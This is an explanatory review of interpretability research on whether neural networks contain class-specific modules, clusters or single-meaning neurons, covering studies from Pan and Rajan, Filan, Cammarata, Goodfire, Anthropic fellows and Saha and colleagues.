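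One method extracts a separate module for each digit from a trained network. To extract the module for zero, it runs images of zeros through the network and removes connections to and from neurons that stay inactive. The remaining network classifies every image as a zero because it lacks the connections needed to recognise other digits. The method therefore restores some of the connections that other digits use, and merges the other nine outputs into a single "not zero" output. Each new image is run through all ten finished modules. If exactly one module identifies the image as its own digit, that digit is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is the digit of the most confident module.

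With the final version of the method, the reassembled modules matched or beat the original network in 9 of the 16 cases and lost about two percentage points in the worst case. But the modules overlapped a lot. Pan and Rajan measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap divided by the combined size. It is 0 for modules that share nothing and 1 for identical ones. The average for each network was between 0.40 and 0.75. Two modules of equal size with an index of 0.55 would share about 70 percent of their contents.

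One variant of the method produced modules with far less overlap, but most of them were inaccurate. In 14 of the 16 networks, the overlap index was 0.14 or lower and accuracy was at most 24 percent. In the other two, the modules still overlapped by about half, and accuracy was 84 and 96 percent. This variant removed connections that the modules needed to recognise other classes, so a better method might separate them more successfully. Still, distinguishing a zero from the other classes evidently uses many of the connections that recognise those classes.

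*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) extends the same steps to convolutional networks. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) reports modules that look very cleanly separated. The module for class 0 identifies its own class with 98 percent accuracy. It scores about 44 to 45 percent when used to identify any of the other nine classes, on a test set where half the examples belong to the target class. A perfect detector of class 0 would score 44.4 percent on that test, because it would wrongly reject every example of the target class and correctly reject eight-ninths of the rest. The modules therefore behave almost exactly like single-class detectors. But these scores measure only the modules' outputs, and two such detectors could still share most of their weights.

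In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) keep the original weights frozen and learn one mask per class, which selects whole neurons or channels. They test the recombined parts on the fifth of inputs where the original network's scores for its top two classes are closest, and the parts must agree with the network on at least 90 percent of these. No two parts may overlap with a Jaccard index above 0.5, and every part must leave out at least 30 percent of the network.

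Only one of Lee and colleagues' networks passed, a small version of the language model BERT that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Its recombined parts disagreed with the original on 5 percent of the close calls, and the highest overlap was 0.36. The same model failed when sorting news articles into four topics, where disagreement was 21 percent. A ResNet-34 and a vision transformer both failed on CIFAR-10, and any change that improved their agreement also increased the overlap. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models keep class information in separate parts while vision models spread it out, but one success on two language datasets is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

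Even that success is hard to interpret. Each part kept half of the maskable units, and two halves chosen at random would have a Jaccard index of about 0.33. The most similar pair of parts overlapped only slightly more than that, so the masks had not converged on one shared core. But the parts weren't separate in the ordinary sense either, since that pair shared just over half of their units. If many different halves of the network can perform the task, the model may simply have spare capacity. None of the comparison methods used random masks, which would have tested this.

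Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026), in *Routing the Lottery*, built class-specific subnetworks during training. They made a separate pruning mask for each CIFAR-10 class from the same starting weights, then trained the surviving weights together. The resulting subnetworks were more accurate than a single pruned network at every level of pruning they tried. With too much pruning, performance fell sharply, which they link to excessive overlap between the masks. This shows that a network can learn to work with class-specific parts, but not that ordinary training produces them.

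### Why a class can have a part but no cluster

It is always possible to extract a part of a classifier that recognises a given class. The crudest method is to copy the whole network and delete the other outputs. Pruning the copy makes this part smaller, but the parts for different classes can still share neurons. Clustering assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so it can't represent this sharing.

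A network might have three detectors, for blue backgrounds, wings and smooth metal. Airplanes need all three, birds need blue backgrounds and wings, and ships need blue backgrounds and metal. Each class relies on a specific set of detectors, but the sets overlap, so no division of the detectors into separate clusters would reproduce them. Removing the blue-background detector hurts all three classes, while deleting only its weight to the "airplane" output hurts only airplanes. Csordás and colleagues worked with weights rather than neurons because one neuron can serve several functions through different weights.

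The two approaches also differ in that a mask is trained with the class labels and can choose from an enormous number of subsets of weights, while weight-based clustering uses no labels. A successful mask search shows that some part of the network is sufficient for the class. Lesioning a cluster affects a single class only if that class depends on the cluster and the other classes don't.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections between attention heads and perceptron layers that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class. For each picture, they make a second version with the object cut out and the background filled in. They then test each connection in turn by replacing its signal with the signal from the altered picture. If the target class keeps nearly all of its lead, they drop the connection from the circuit. Because these circuits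 are made of connections, two of them can include the same attention head but use different connections from it. They argue that this can separate the roles of polysemantic neurons better than a list of neurons can.

Searches for class-specific neurons also find neurons that are selective for more than one class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) searched an audio model and found 26 neurons common to classical music and jazz. Switching them off affected classification more than switching off random neurons did, and it improved accuracy on country and pop.

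How well a class's part performs on its own can depend on what it leaves out. *Certified Circuits* (2026) found that class circuits of intermediate size in image classifiers were the most accurate on their class, because small ones lacked necessary neurons and large ones included competing features. Some circuits were more accurate on their class than the full network, but a circuit that assigned every image to one class would score 100 percent on that class. A useful part must also reject the other classes, which is why Pan and Rajan had to put connections back.

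*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids several weaknesses of the class-range test by comparing circuits with one another. The study found circuits for six tasks in the language model Gemma-2-2B, then measured how much accuracy on each task fell after removing its own circuit and after removing those of the other five. For circuits made of neurons, the share of original accuracy lost was about 30 percentage points higher, on average, when the task's own circuit was removed. Circuits made of larger components showed no difference. Two of the six tasks showed no difference at any level of detail. The other four, addition and three question-answering tasks, depended most on their own neurons, but removing another task's circuit still reduced their accuracy by between 26 and 31 percent.

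## Whether missing class clusters count against the feature view

When Hod and colleagues removed clusters from image classifiers, the damage usually spread more evenly across classes than when they removed random neurons. This is puzzling if neurons detect things like wheels and fur, which matter for only some classes. Filan took it as a reason to doubt that neurons represent features a person would recognise.

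### The argument in steps

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If neurons represent high-level features, groups of strongly connected neurons should each serve particular output classes.
2. In trained image classifiers, such groups mostly do not serve particular classes.
3. So neurons probably do not represent high-level features.

Filan concludes only that the missing class clusters are grounds for suspicion about the feature view. The second premise is fairly secure for the networks Hod and colleagues tested, apart from a few possible exceptions among those trained on CIFAR-10. The first premise is a guess about how neurons with clear meanings would connect to each other.

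Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that guess. If $F$ is the feature view and $N$ is the finding that clusters don't specialise by class, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid N)}{P(\text{not } F \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid F)}{P(N \mid \text{not } F)} \cdot \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose someone starts out giving the feature view a probability of 50 percent, and thinks $N$ has a probability of 90 percent if the view is false and 80 percent if it is true. Learning $N$ should lower their probability for the feature view to 47 percent. For it to fall to 20 percent, they would have to think that a network with interpretable neurons has a more than 75 percent chance of having class clusters.

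### How features can exist without class clusters

An output class is only one kind of high-level feature. Others, such as wheels or fur, can serve several classes, but they can't fully explain the missing class clusters. A cluster of wheel detectors would still matter more for trucks than for frogs, so its class range would be large. Detectors for edges and textures fit the result better.

A cluster can also affect several classes when each of its neurons affects only one. Imagine a toy classifier with two classes, cars and cats, and one layer of four neurons that detect wheels, windows, fur and whiskers. Removing any neuron lowers accuracy on its own class by 10 points. If a clustering algorithm groups wheels with fur and windows with whiskers, removing either cluster lowers accuracy on both classes by 10 points, so the class range is zero. Four of the six possible pairs of neurons mix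 the classes like this. The other two have a range of 20, so a random pair averages 6.7. The clusters are therefore less class-specific than random groups, as in the real networks, even though each neuron has an obvious meaning and affects only one class.

Ordinary training could produce clusters like these. To distinguish cars from cats, a later neuron might add the evidence from a wheel detector and subtract the evidence from a fur detector. It would have strong weights to both detectors, so clustering a graph that ignores the signs of weights would tend to group them together.

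A network can also have class clusters without interpretable features. If ten small networks each learn to recognise one digit and someone places them side by side, the combined network has a perfect cluster for every class, whether or not a person could interpret the neurons inside each small network.

Finally, the features may correspond to directions instead of neurons. Let $x_1$ measure how strongly a picture shows wheels and $x_2$ how strongly it shows fur, both between 0 and 1, and let two hidden neurons compute

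$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

The next layer can recover both features exactly:

$$y_1 = h_1 + h_2 - 1 = 2x_1, \qquad y_2 = h_1 - h_2 + 1 = 2x_2$$

Neither hidden neuron represents wheels or fur alone, but their sum represents one and their difference the other. Every weight has an absolute value of 1, so there are no weaker connections to cut between clusters. This network's lowest possible n-cut for two clusters is 1, compared with 0.18 for the earlier six-neuron network, even though it too keeps its two features completely separate from input to output. Saha and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks, where two tasks used separable directions but mostly the same neurons.

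Defending the feature view in terms of directions makes it harder to test, because a layer has infinitely many directions and a determined researcher can usually find one that matches some concept. The claim that the typical neuron is understandable is easier to test and, if true, more useful, since nobody would have to search for the right directions first.

Researchers could test the first premise directly by judging how interpretable each neuron in VGG-16 is, clustering the network, and checking whether clusters of interpretable neurons specialise more than the others do. Hod and colleagues tested only the clusters, by lesioning them.

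### Networks that predict reward in CoinRun

Filan's other evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Filan trained networks to predict the reward for a transition, which is one frame followed by the next. The obvious features to look for are the character, the coin and the distance between them.

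The networks had low error on new transitions from the ordinary game. But after applying several interpretability tools, Filan concluded that the networks did not adequately represent the relevant features and badly mispredicted reward on unfamiliar inputs.

Filan used feature visualisation to raise the predicted reward, starting from either a real transition or one edited to move the character and coin to the left.

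| Steps of adjustment | Predicted reward, real transition | Predicted reward, edited transition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 25 |
| 16 | 96 | 46 |
| 32 | 158 | 125 |
| 64 | 229 | 130 |
| 128 | 1,401 | 1,217 |

By the last step, random-looking pixels filled almost the whole frame. When Filan built a transition from scratch to maximise the prediction, the network predicted a reward of 724 for it. The transition contained high-contrast shapes and changed from yellow and pink in the first frame to cyan in the second, and a person would not see a character reaching a coin in it.

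A prediction of 1,401 in a game with a maximum reward of 10 is wrong, but it is weak evidence about features. A ReLU network has no built-in upper limit on its output, and ordinary play includes no extreme pixel patterns for it to learn from. Even a good coin detector could produce values that are far too high if someone optimized its input to increase them.

The early steps are more informative. In the real transition, the first visible change was a fuzzy area around the character and the coin. In the edited transition, a fuzzy ball appeared around them in their new position, and the network had predicted a nearly correct reward of 9.8 before any adjustment. In this example at least, the network evidently responded to something about the character and coin wherever they were in the frame. This is some evidence for a feature, though perhaps a crude one, such as a yellow patch touching a pale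 one.

Filan also edited 16 transitions by hand to find out which details mattered. Some edits changed the arrangement, such as by placing the coin above the character or extending the platform beyond the coin, where there is normally a wall. Others removed the coin, replaced it with an enemy, or painted large parts of the background in the coin's colours. Such edits can separate cues that almost always appear together in ordinary play. A network that had learned to detect a wall beside something yellow would do well in the normal game but fail when an edit removed the coin and left the wall and the colour in place.

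Filan used probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the distance to the coin, from a network's activations. If a probe fails to recover a quantity, the network may not represent it, or may represent it in a form the probe can't read. Distance is also more detail than the network may need, because the reward depends on whether the character reaches the coin. A network that treated gaps of 20 and 40 pixels the same way could still predict every reward correctly.

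Filan then trained the network further on examples meant to fool it. Afterwards, the visualisations had yellow pixels where the coin usually is and a bluish-white smudge that looked like the character. They were a little more recognisable than before, but still far from a clear picture of the game.

The study is good evidence that a network can predict well without representing what its designers would expect. It is weaker evidence against features in general, because the network may have relied on other features that are also easy to name, like the colour of the coin or the nearby wall. It also gives little support to the program view, since Filan's tools did not clearly show what the networks computed.

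Results from networks that predict a single number in a single game are also hard to generalise. A network that plays the game must respond to enemies and gaps as well, so it is more likely to represent them. Filan studied reward predictors because they might resemble the "motivation systems" of trained agents. If they do, an agent might skilfully pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. That would matter a great deal for safety, but the agent could still have interpretable neurons.

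Adversarial examples raise a similar problem for image classifiers. These are pictures that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. If a network recognised cats by their ears and whiskers, a faint pattern of noise should not make it label a cat as a truck. But a classifier may also use faint patterns that help predict the class in its training data. Such patterns would be features, but not ones a person would recognise. So adversarial examples suggest that a network doesn't rely only on interpretable features, but they don't show what proportion of its neurons have a clear meaning.

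### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

Studying the neurons themselves gives more direct evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons the language model Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars" and compared its scores for the singular and plural forms of the next verb.

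They first scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the correct choice. Let $x$ be the original sentence and $x'$ the same sentence with the subject changed from plural to singular or the reverse. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, the score of neuron $v$ is

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

averaged over 300 pairs of sentences. The first factor is how much the neuron's activation depends on the subject, and the second is how much the answer depends on the neuron. To make the second factor less noisy, they calculated it in a simplified version of the model, in which every non-linear step became multiplication by a fixed number for that sentence. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit and tested it in the original model on 40 new pairs.

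The tests use a scale on which the intact model scores 1 and a model with every neuron fixed at its average activation scores 0. Faithfulness is the score when only the neurons outside the circuit are fixed. Suppose the intact model rates the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, and the fully fixed model rates them equally. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is the score when only the neurons in the circuit are fixed. If the remaining neurons produce a gap of 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

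A circuit of about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the roughly 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, came close to perfect on both. It was about as small as circuits built with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be useful.

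The earlier results were poor partly because researchers had compared sparse autoencoders with what each perceptron layer adds to the residual stream, where every position mixes many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

This shows that the model needs few neurons for the task, but not that each has a clear meaning. The attention layers also kept working, and fixing a neuron at its average preserves whatever it does equally for all the sentences, such as signalling that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons are therefore the ones that distinguish singular from plural, and the model needs many others to write a sentence.

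A second experiment tested something closer to meaning. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. Like the car detector in InceptionV1, these neurons fit both the feature view and the program view.

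### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* set off a public dispute by making a much bolder case for neurons. Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence of tangled neurons. He has a commercial interest in models being understandable, because he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company worth $1.25 billion in February according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. But he also helped write the 2020 study that made that evidence famous, and is now arguing against his own earlier conclusions.

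The main example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues had found no property that the two share, but Cammarata looked at the same pictures again and decided that the neuron detects a V shape, like the outline of a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle.

The V-shape explanation predicts how the neuron responds to other things. IBTimes UK reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes lower its activation. The new examples are better evidence than the original pictures of cats and cars, which the explanation was invented to fit. A stronger test would use the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron responds to thousands of randomly chosen photographs,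 since V shapes are common and the neuron can't respond strongly to all of them.

Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This makes the claim more modest. A pure V detector would respond to the shape in any kind of object, whereas a neuron that responds more strongly to cats and cars could reasonably count as having one meaning or two. The revision doesn't change his main point that the combination isn't arbitrary.

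Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector whose signal spreads into neurons that mainly detect dogs. In 2020, he and Olah thought the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, he found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. It would make sense for a neuron that detects something facing left, for example, to take input from both car and dog detectors. If Cammarata is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real image network is not superposition, but the evidence from toy models is unaffected.

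Cammarata's retraining experiments test the explanation more broadly. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, he found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. Larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

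These results also weaken the argument that missing class clusters count against the feature view. A neuron for V shapes or left-facing objects helps the network recognise many classes, so removing it would spread the damage across those classes. Removing a neuron for cars in general would not, but that neuron might still share a cluster with neurons for other things.

### How many neurons have one main job

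For language models, Cammarata's estimates concern neuron poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. A ReLU neuron has only a positive end, but many recent language models use neurons whose activation is the product of two quantities:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, $g$ and $u$ are its two sets of incoming weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, and when it is open, the second factor can make the activation $a$ strongly positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations shift the stream in opposite directions.

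In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. Between 2 and 4 percent remain unexplained. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share with one main job, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two ends counts as two poles with one job each. If the two ends were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each end.

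The percentages also depend on how much of a neuron's weak activity counts. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic, which may also be weakly active on text about other voyages or steam engines. Including these cases makes the neuron look less specific, though still not random. He warns against treating the overall percentage as precise, and says he included it partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

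He also examined GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of them by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons.

With a sample that large, chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the two figures use different standards for what counts as understood. The model is the same, so the increase must come entirely from that change and from better tools, but nobody has separated the two effects. Comparing 1.7 percent with the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B is even less informative, because the model and the unit of counting also changed. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point on thezvi,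 though he still considers the work important.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history explains the combination, but the three kinds of text share no single property, and a person who knew only that the neuron was active could not tell which kind had caused it. The neuron is "clean" in that its meanings belong together for a reason, but the feature view usually requires more than that.

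### Objections and follow-up studies

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also thought several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

He also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but never all of it. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The difficulty is real, though, because even a layer of 1,000 neurons has almost half a million pairs.

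Other critics were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

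These criticisms came before Goodfire published its technical results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, gave a more careful definition of what a neuron does. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations that had similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

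This partly answers the complaint about loose definitions, since a mode depends on measured causes and effects, not on whether someone can think of a phrase that covers every example. It also moves the defence of neurons towards the program view, because Tigges and colleagues treat a neuron's role in the computation as more important than the similarity of the texts that activate it. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

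The results apply mainly to strong activations. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations at every step raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This supports ignoring weak activations when describing what a neuron usually does. It gives less support for ignoring them when looking for rare and dangerous behaviour, which could depend on weak activations without noticeably affecting the average error.

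They also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict new behaviour. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95 percent accuracy. The test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a specialised neuron. The description "boats" would probably pass even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic.

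In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model guessed, token by token, from the description. This undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neuron contributes when it is strongly active, but they miss a substantial part.

Any such score needs a comparison with an untrained network. Researchers have obtained high automated interpretability scores for features of transformers with random weights. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and some of its units will happen to respond to particular words. A good description can therefore reflect the structure of language rather than anything the model learned. The test that repairs damage is less prone to this problem because it measures an effect on a trained model's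 predictions.

Evidence from outside Goodfire followed on 23 November, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a language model's neurons and what the neurons add to its output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated from the inputs alone, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

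In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time, so a person examining a particular prediction would seldom see this happen. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So even if individual neurons are readable, understanding how a model recalls something requires finding out which of them work together.

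## Functional groups that do not line up with weight clusters

Researchers can guess which neurons work together by clustering the weights. They can also record the neurons' activity while the network runs, or change that activity and observe the effect on the output. These activity-based methods often find clearer groups, but the groups need not match the weight clusters.

### Grouping neurons by their inputs and by their effects

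Two neurons can respond to the same thing and still have different effects. In a digit classifier, two neurons might both detect a closed loop at the top of the picture, with one raising the score for "nine" and the other lowering the score for "one". Two others might detect different strokes but both raise the score for "four". Lange and colleagues tested whether grouping neurons by what they respond to (upstream similarity) gives the same groups as grouping them by their effects (downstream similarity).

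They trained more than 300 perceptrons on handwritten digits and compared every pair of neurons within each hidden layer. If $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on picture $x_k$ and $y_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, two of their measures are

$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|, \qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_c \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

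$S^{\text{up}}$ is high when the two neurons' activations rise and fall together over the $K$ pictures. $S^{\text{down}}$ is high when small changes to the two neurons change the class scores in the same way. Both measures ignore sign, so neurons with exactly opposite activations or effects also count as similar. Lange and colleagues added another upstream and another downstream measure, plus a rescaled version of each of the four. For each of the eight measures, they searched for the division of the layer with the highest modularity $Q$.

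The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. This was also true in wider and deeper networks. The mismatch would mean little if a layer could be divided equally well in several ways, so Lange and colleagues scored the upstream groups on the downstream similarities and vice versa. The mismatch remained. Training made the two sets of groups only slightly more similar.

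Dropout raised $Q$ more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, especially for the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower $Q$ and that all the measures would agree. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of each other, presumably so that one could replace another that was switched off during training. They suggest that the same redundancy may explain why dropout strengthened the weight clusters that Filan and colleagues found. If so, part of that clustering reflects duplication more than division of labour.

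All these networks only classified digits, a task that may not have separate parts for a network to learn. The two ways of grouping neurons might agree better on a task with such parts.

### Two functions can share both neurons

The network for wheels and fur described earlier kept its two features separate although each neuron mixed them. A similar pair of neurons shows what lesions do in such a case. Suppose a network needs a number $a$ for one task and a number $b$ for another, and stores them in two neurons as

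$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Later layers can recover both numbers exactly, since $a = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (h_2-h_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The table shows what they would recover after different lesions if $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.4.

| Lesion | Recovered $a$ | Recovered $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Neuron $h_1$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
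| Neuron $h_2$ | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Direction for $a$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Direction for $b$ | 0.8 | 0 |

Switching off either neuron corrupts both numbers, but removing the direction that encodes one number deletes only that number. Clustering by activity would not reveal this. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by the same amount, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated, so clustering with $S^{\text{up}}$ would put each neuron in its own group, and each group would hold half of both functions.

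A rotation preserves angles, so it can only separate functions whose directions are perpendicular. If the network instead stores $h_1 = a + 0.6b$ and $h_2 = 0.8b$, the directions for $a$ and $b$ are 53 degrees apart, and no rotation puts them on separate axes. A general linear map can also stretch and shear, so it can recover $b$ as $h_2/0.8$ and $a$ as $h_1 - 0.75h_2$.

Saha and colleagues therefore search at three levels for a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the modularity score) that turns the activations $h$ into $z = Qh$. They split $z$ into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. At the first level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons. At the second, it may rotate the activations, and at the third, it may be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches them.

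### Double dissociation in recurrent networks

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ so that a linear readout of block A could produce the right answers for task A, and a linear readout of block B could do the same for task B. They then lesioned one block at a time on new trials. At every time step, they applied $Q$, set the block to zero and converted the result back into neuron activations before the network continued.

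Their double-dissociation index compares the intended damage with the side effects:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the drop in accuracy on task $i$ after lesioning its own block, and $c_i$ is the drop on the same task after lesioning the other block. The index uses the smaller $s_i$ and the larger $c_i$, so it is high only if both lesions are selective.

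In one experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. The table gives their average accuracy after lesions found with a linear map.

| Lesion | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The smaller intended drop is 31 points and the larger side effect is 4, so these averages give an index of about 0.28. This is better than it looks, because guessing between two possible answers gives 50 percent accuracy, which means the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Sorting neurons and rotating them both gave scores near zero, so the two functions seem to use directions that aren't perpendicular. The separation is also incomplete, because lesioning the remainder lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks.

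The networks trained on eleven tasks gave these scores for responding opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli:

| Search | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, while tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74 percent of neurons varied much more during one task than during the other, compared with 30 percent in the tanh networks. A more thorough search for the right neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08.

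A response counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers would be right about a fifth of the time. A lesion that reduced one task to guessing and spared the other would score between 0.75 and 0.8. The softplus networks came close to that range after a rotation, while the tanh networks got a bit more than halfway there with a linear map. The softplus score was slightly lower with a linear map than with a rotation. Since every rotation is a linear map, the search doesn't always find the best map.

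### Whether the search creates the separation

A linear map on 256 neurons has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so a search that flexible might be able to separate anything. The procedure also makes success more likely, because Saha and colleagues estimated how selective the lesions would be at regular intervals during training and kept the version of $Q$ with the best estimate.

Three controls make it unlikely that the result is an artifact of the search. The first used tasks that should overlap. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other added a delay between them, the best score from any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. Scores were almost the same when the second task added a cue about which stimuli to attend to instead of a delay.

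A control for the motion and colour networks used 100 random maps per network that stretched the activations exactly as much as the learned map did. The average score was 0.26 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps, and 0.01 for new maps trained after shuffling the correct answers. The maps' flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce the dissociation, and since the scores come from lesions, the networks must depend on the directions that the search found.

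That dependence has to be tested separately, because a network can carry information along a direction without relying on it. In the same networks, the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence accounted for 77 percent of the variation in that evidence, but removing the direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three-level search to image models that other researchers had trained. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, then trained $Q$ to place versions of the same scene close together in one block (content) and pictures in the same style close together in another (style). They tested $Q$ on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles by finding each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block.

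When a linear map was used on the transformer Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. Neighbours in the content block shared its scene five times as often as neighbours in the style block. A rotation gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6. Sorting neurons gave 1.1 and 1.0, so it barely separated style from content. Most other designs followed the same pattern, but the ratios for ResNets stayed close to 1 even with a linear map.

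For language models, the team separated grammar from meaning using paraphrases of a sentence and new sentences built on its grammatical template. In Pythia 410M with a linear map, the meaning block ranked a sentence with matching grammar first 6 percent as often as the grammar block did. The grammar block ranked a paraphrase first 34 percent as often as the meaning block did. When the search could only sort neurons into blocks, these figures were 67 and 84 percent. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often repeat words from the original, so the meaning block may partly be matching vocabulary.

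The study's abstract attributes these results to ablation, but the methods section describes only retrieval. Nobody removed the content directions and checked whether the model could still recognise objects, which Saha and colleagues name as a natural next step. Until someone runs that test, the image and language results, like the best-predicting motion direction, show only that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, not that the model uses them separately.

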